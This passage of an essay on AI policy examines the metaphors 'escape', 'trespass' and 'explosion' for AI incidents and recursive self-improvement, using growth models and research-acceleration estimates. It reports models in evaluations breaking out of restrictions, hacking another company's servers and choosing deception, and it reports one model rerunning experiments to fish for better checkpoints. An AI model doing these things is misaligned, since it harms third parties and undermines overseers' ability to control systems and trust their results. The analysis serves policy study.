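"Trespass" draws attention to the owner of the property, whom "escape" leaves out. A headline about a cage invites readers to think about the company that built it rather than the company whose servers the model broke into. "Trespass" also works when there is no wall, as in the UK case. In law, people who walk onto a neighbour's land believing it is their own are still trespassing, so a model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation would not make the entry more acceptable to the owner. But the metaphor is useful only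 if the law specifies which company must pay. It also does not cover anything that OpenAI's agents did inside OpenAI's own network.

"Misconfiguration" is nearly literal, and it accurately describes how the models got online in Anthropic's incidents. Miner concludes from it that schools buying AI products should check the actual network settings, because a supplier's assurance that a tool has no internet access is only a description. The word is wrong for the UK case, where the setting was deliberate, and for OpenAI's, where the models overcame a restriction that was in place. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) contends in its summary line that the breakouts "reveal evaluation flaws, not rogue models". The records show both flawed tests and models that behaved badly in them.

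Sealing every test off from the internet, the obvious remedy for an escape or a leak, may lead a developer to underestimate a model and then release it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues in the Chinese report that some tests may need controlled access to real online services to show what a model can do. UK AISI instead controls which parts of the internet a model can reach, watches each test as it runs, and requires testers to justify any access.

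### Kill switches and public opinion

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely linked to these events. Its announcement said OpenAI's model had "escaped its testing sandbox". After the UK disclosure, the bill's sponsors argued that the findings made the bill more urgent, according to Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. UK AISI, however, had stated that "this was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment".

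In each of these cases, people could stop the models but didn't know that they needed to. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the security alert. OpenAI started stopping its test runs on 19 July, the day its alarm went off. That was 54 days after an agent first gained unintended internet access and about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August. A duty to keep a working off switch may be sensible, but it wouldn't address this problem. A law that did would require monitoring and deadlines for responding to alerts. OpenAI has since adopted such a deadline. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

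Xinhua's report lists other government activity that summer, including a meeting between American officials and AI companies about safety tests, and European Union duties that took effect on 2 August. The EU had set its timetable in 2024, so the incidents can't explain it. The kill switch bill was a response to the incidents, but its sponsors might have introduced it even if every newspaper had written "hacked" instead of "escaped".

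Polls would have the same problem. If researchers asked the same questions in June and September 2026, any change in opinion would combine the effects of the events, the words used for them and other news. Suppose support for a safety law had risen from 50 to 58 per cent. Going by the 2019 meta-analysis, changing a few metaphorical words would account for less than 2 of those 8 points. Weeks of headlines about cages might have shifted opinion more than a single reading in an experiment does, but a poll alone could not show this, because nearly everyone who heard about the escape also heard that a company's models had hacked someone.

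## Explosion, take-off and chain reaction as pictures of self-improvement

Metaphors for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that helps build still better AI, are mostly about the future, unlike "escape". Someone who accepts that an "explosion" is coming also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a view of how fast it will be and what anyone can do once it starts.

### Explosions, runways and wheels

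The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the best-known argument in 1965, and Yudkowsky (2013) quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's quotation leaves out this condition, but *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes it.

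Good's argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but it doesn't establish how much better or how soon. If each generation took ten years to design the next and made it 1 per cent better, his reasoning would still hold, but the word "explosion" would not fit.

"Take-off" was already familiar from economics, where Walt Rostow had used it in the 1950s for the point when a country's growth begins to sustain itself. In writing about AI, a "hard takeoff" is a very fast one. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, and soon designs better hardware too. A real aircraft picks up speed along a runway in full view, the pilot can brake until too little runway is left, and the aircraft levels off after the climb.

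Technology companies often talk about a "flywheel", meaning that each success makes the next one easier. The word suggests something slow to start and hard to stop. But a real flywheel only stores the energy that somebody puts into it, and friction slows it down once they stop pushing, so the metaphor taken literally describes self-improvement that doesn't sustain itself. "Loop" implies even less, because a loop can also keep things steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

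| Picture | Speed | Warning | Chance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Almost instant | Only before it starts | None once it starts |
| Chain reaction | Anything from slow to instant | Instruments, if someone understands the material | Control rods, if someone fitted them beforehand |
| Take-off | Builds up, then climbs | The length of the runway | Until it is too late to brake |
| Flywheel | Slow at first | Plenty | Stop pushing and wait |
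| Loop | Unspecified | Unspecified | Break any link |

### When growth feeds on itself

A simple equation covers most of these pictures. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose it grows at a rate that depends on how capable AI already is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^r$$

The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into growth. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes equally long. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it is more than 1, each is quicker. Starting from *A* = 1, with *c* at 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values:

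| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

After one year, the fastest curve is only 14 per cent above the slowest, a gap that an imprecise test could easily miss. By the third year, the difference is obvious. The doubling times give an earlier clue. With *r* at 1.5, the first doubling takes about 14 months and the second about 10, whereas with *r* at 0.5 they take 20 and 28 months.

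No real process reaches infinity, but the equation lets each improvement speed up the next without limit, as if designing, testing and training a model could take no time. In practice, experiments have to run on chips, and factories have to make more chips when those run out. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, an account of a Google DeepMind paper on superintelligence, describes growth that either heads towards infinity in finite time or follows an S-curve, flattening when experiments, hardware or money can't keep up. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes several overlapping S-curves, one for each kind of work that AI learns to help with. Progress would then come in bursts, and someone in the middle of one could mistake it for an explosion.

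Bottlenecks lower *r*. Suppose research needs both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K*, and that new ideas get harder to find as AI improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A \times \frac{L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here α is how much labour matters compared with experiments, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the supply of chips stays fixed, then *r* = 1 + α − β. Growth speeds up only if α is larger than β. With β at 0.7, *r* would be 1.3 if only labour mattered (α = 1), and growth would accelerate. If labour and experiments mattered equally (α = 0.5), *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take longer than the last. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree that AI will do all the research and still disagree about whether an explosion will follow.

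### Counting what each improvement yields

Yudkowsky starts from a chain reaction instead of an explosion. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The number *k* is how many neutrons each one leads to on average. For AI, it would be how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. The total from one initial improvement is

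$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and then the process dies out. With *k* at 0.99, it leads to a hundred. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. The early rounds look much the same either way, because after five rounds a *k* of 0.99 gives 0.95 new improvements per round and a *k* of 1.01 gives 1.05.

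Anyone who calls self-improvement an explosion assumes that *k* is above 1, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, openly stated a similar assumption as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis may be true, but testing it requires measurement, and improvements are harder to count than neutrons because they differ so much in size.

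A *k* above 1 doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. They shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The reaction grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, when fission products break down. Yudkowsky calculates that at the same *k* without these late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, rewriting software corresponds to the neutrons released immediately, and building a chip factory corresponds to the late ones.

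The chain reaction is a good picture of how an AI's abilities could grow but a poor one of how the AI could be controlled. Fermi could withdraw a control rod a few inches at a time because he understood uranium and had predicted what would happen. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands minds that well. He also warns in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, and he notes that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out, while an AI with goals might.

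Yudkowsky's paper leaves the value of *k* open. It describes a "fizzle" with *k* below 1, in which ever larger investments bring ever smaller gains; a "combustion" with *k* slightly above 1; and an "explosion" with *k* far above 1.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

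AI can automate a large part of research without speeding up the whole very much. If AI does 30 per cent of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 73 per cent of the original time, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Making that 30 per cent instant would hardly help further.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains and in its release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. But he didn't claim that the loop ran by itself, and AI can contribute a lot to progress that is no faster than before. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster improvement. The term "recursive self-improvement" causes much of the confusion, because Faisal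 applies it to AI that tunes settings and generates training data, while readers who know it from Good's argument will imagine a machine designing its successor alone.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

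- On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers brings the estimate down to 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but is very unsure of this.

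Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. But the index covers well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

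The trend is less clear in public data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The faster trend appears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In METR's own work on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

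None of this yields a value for *r*. A company that doubles its speed once and then stays at the new speed has had a large, one-time gain. To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how the growth rate changes as capability rises:

$$r = 1 + \frac{\ln(\text{new growth rate} / \text{old growth rate})}{\ln(\text{new capability} / \text{old capability})}$$

If the growth rate doubled while capability rose tenfold, and nothing else changed, *r* would be about 1.3. But METR thinks that causes besides AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The value of *r* also depends on the scale used to measure capability. On a scale where each tenfold gain counts as one point, exponential growth becomes a straight line, and *r* falls from 1 to 0 without any change in the AI. Ho and Whitfill, at the research group Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and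 that experiments are the best way to improve it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If better methods and more computing power for training used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, output depends on the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which seems consistent with her figure, although people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

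Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also illustrates a bottleneck, because a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much progress the next tenfold gain in labour produces.

Tests of AI working alone give more modest results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for running more slowly. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement, and reran nearly identical experiments "purely to fish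 for better checkpoints", in its own words. Newer models that already knew of the published method did better but still fell short of it.

This was one task, and Owen and Bye add that models are improving exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects more broadly that most tests of AI systems as researchers cover narrow tasks where success is easy to check. In the two open-ended projects it describes, agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

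The Epoch AI experiment and METR's report are compatible because METR measured what a company's staff and its AI achieve together, while Epoch AI tested what AI achieves alone. METR also found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon, but in late 2026 AI self-improvement still depends on people.

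### Gradual change

Yudkowsky attributes the "combustion" view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the summary. In this view, the world is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, which has produced steady exponential growth. Replacing some of those agents with machines changes the growth rate gradually, as machines become cheaper and do more of the work. No single AI takes off, because no single agent contributes more than a tiny part of progress in computer science.

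Even the "gradual" view predicts fast growth. Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double every month to a year, compared with about every two decades today. The disagreement is more about whether growth will happen across the whole economy or inside one system than about whether it will be fast.

Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming and science made humanity richer without making anyone's neurons faster, whereas an AI can use what it learns to improve its own algorithms, so he considers past growth a poor guide. He also argues that evolution got from early hominids to modern humans without taking exponentially more time for each step, which suggests that returns to improving a mind do not shrink quickly. However, evolution is very different from engineering, and the second argument depends heavily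 on how one measures a step.

The evidence from 2026 does not fully support either side. One company may be progressing much faster than the field, which would be unexpected on Hanson's view. But it still depends on its staff, other firms' chips and ideas published elsewhere, so it is far from a machine improving itself in isolation.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also argue that change will be gradual, but for other reasons. Better AI methods affect the world only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. The two expect hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm, to adopt AI slowly however capable it becomes.

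This argument is persuasive about hospitals but less so about AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it. Self-improvement could therefore be fast inside a company while change stays slow everywhere else. The public would then see little sign of it, much as METR's estimate depended on models that outsiders could not use.

### Misjudging growth

Most people underestimate exponential growth. In the traditional story, a ruler agrees to pay for a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square as on the one before, then discovers that the last square alone requires about nine quintillion grains. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that even highly educated people make this mistake, and that knowing about it doesn't prevent it. They suggest this is one reason scenarios of rapid self-improvement, such as *AI 2027*,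 seem unrealistic to readers.

The suggestion is plausible, but the research is about growth in general. In their own test of messages, they didn't ask anyone to predict how fast AI would improve, and they didn't compare words such as "explosion" and "take-off". The other experiments on AI metaphors and wording described earlier didn't do either of these things.

If people underestimate growth, "explosion" might correct the error by replacing a calculation they do badly with an image they understand. It could just as easily make them overestimate growth, since the image is the same whether *r* is 1.5 or 0.5. An experiment could test this by showing readers the same growth rule and the same figures for the first two years, labelled "explosion", "take-off", "flywheel" or simply "growth". Readers would estimate the figure for year three, then say whether they supported limits on AI research.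 The year-three question has a correct answer, unlike the question of how to reduce crime in Addison, so the experiment could measure both whether the metaphor changes opinion and whether it helps people reason.

### Limits, adaptation and indicators

If self-improvement is an explosion, people have to prevent it or make it safe beforehand, so the metaphor favours early limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down and warned that self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". But governments must impose early limits before anyone knows whether *k* is above 1. If it isn't, the limits delay useful research to prevent an explosion that would not have happened. The metaphor can also support a race, since a country that expects one decisive explosion may want to cause it first.

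Picturing self-improvement as a flywheel or a slow combustion favours adaptation. People can see the change coming, so they can strengthen computer security, retrain workers and amend laws as problems appear. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Adaptation works badly if the change speeds up faster than institutions can respond. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* takes a middle position and argues that automated AI research deserves targeted policy action whatever the outcome.

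The take-off and chain reaction metaphors both direct attention to measurement. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it, which would let people track automation over time. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

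This measure has already proved difficult to apply. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thinks the company has crossed it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, which a regulator could set in advance. The rest comes from the data, most of which the company controls.

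Delay matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a regulator notices a speed-up in year two of the growth model and takes 18 months to agree on a response. With *r* at 0.5, capability rises from 2.3 to 3.5 in the meantime, and the response is probably still useful. With *r* at 1, it rises from 2.7 to 5.8. With *r* at 1.5, it rises from 4 to 64, and the response was designed for a much less capable system. A response agreed beforehand, which takes effect when the indicator reaches a set level, would avoid most of that delay in all three cases.
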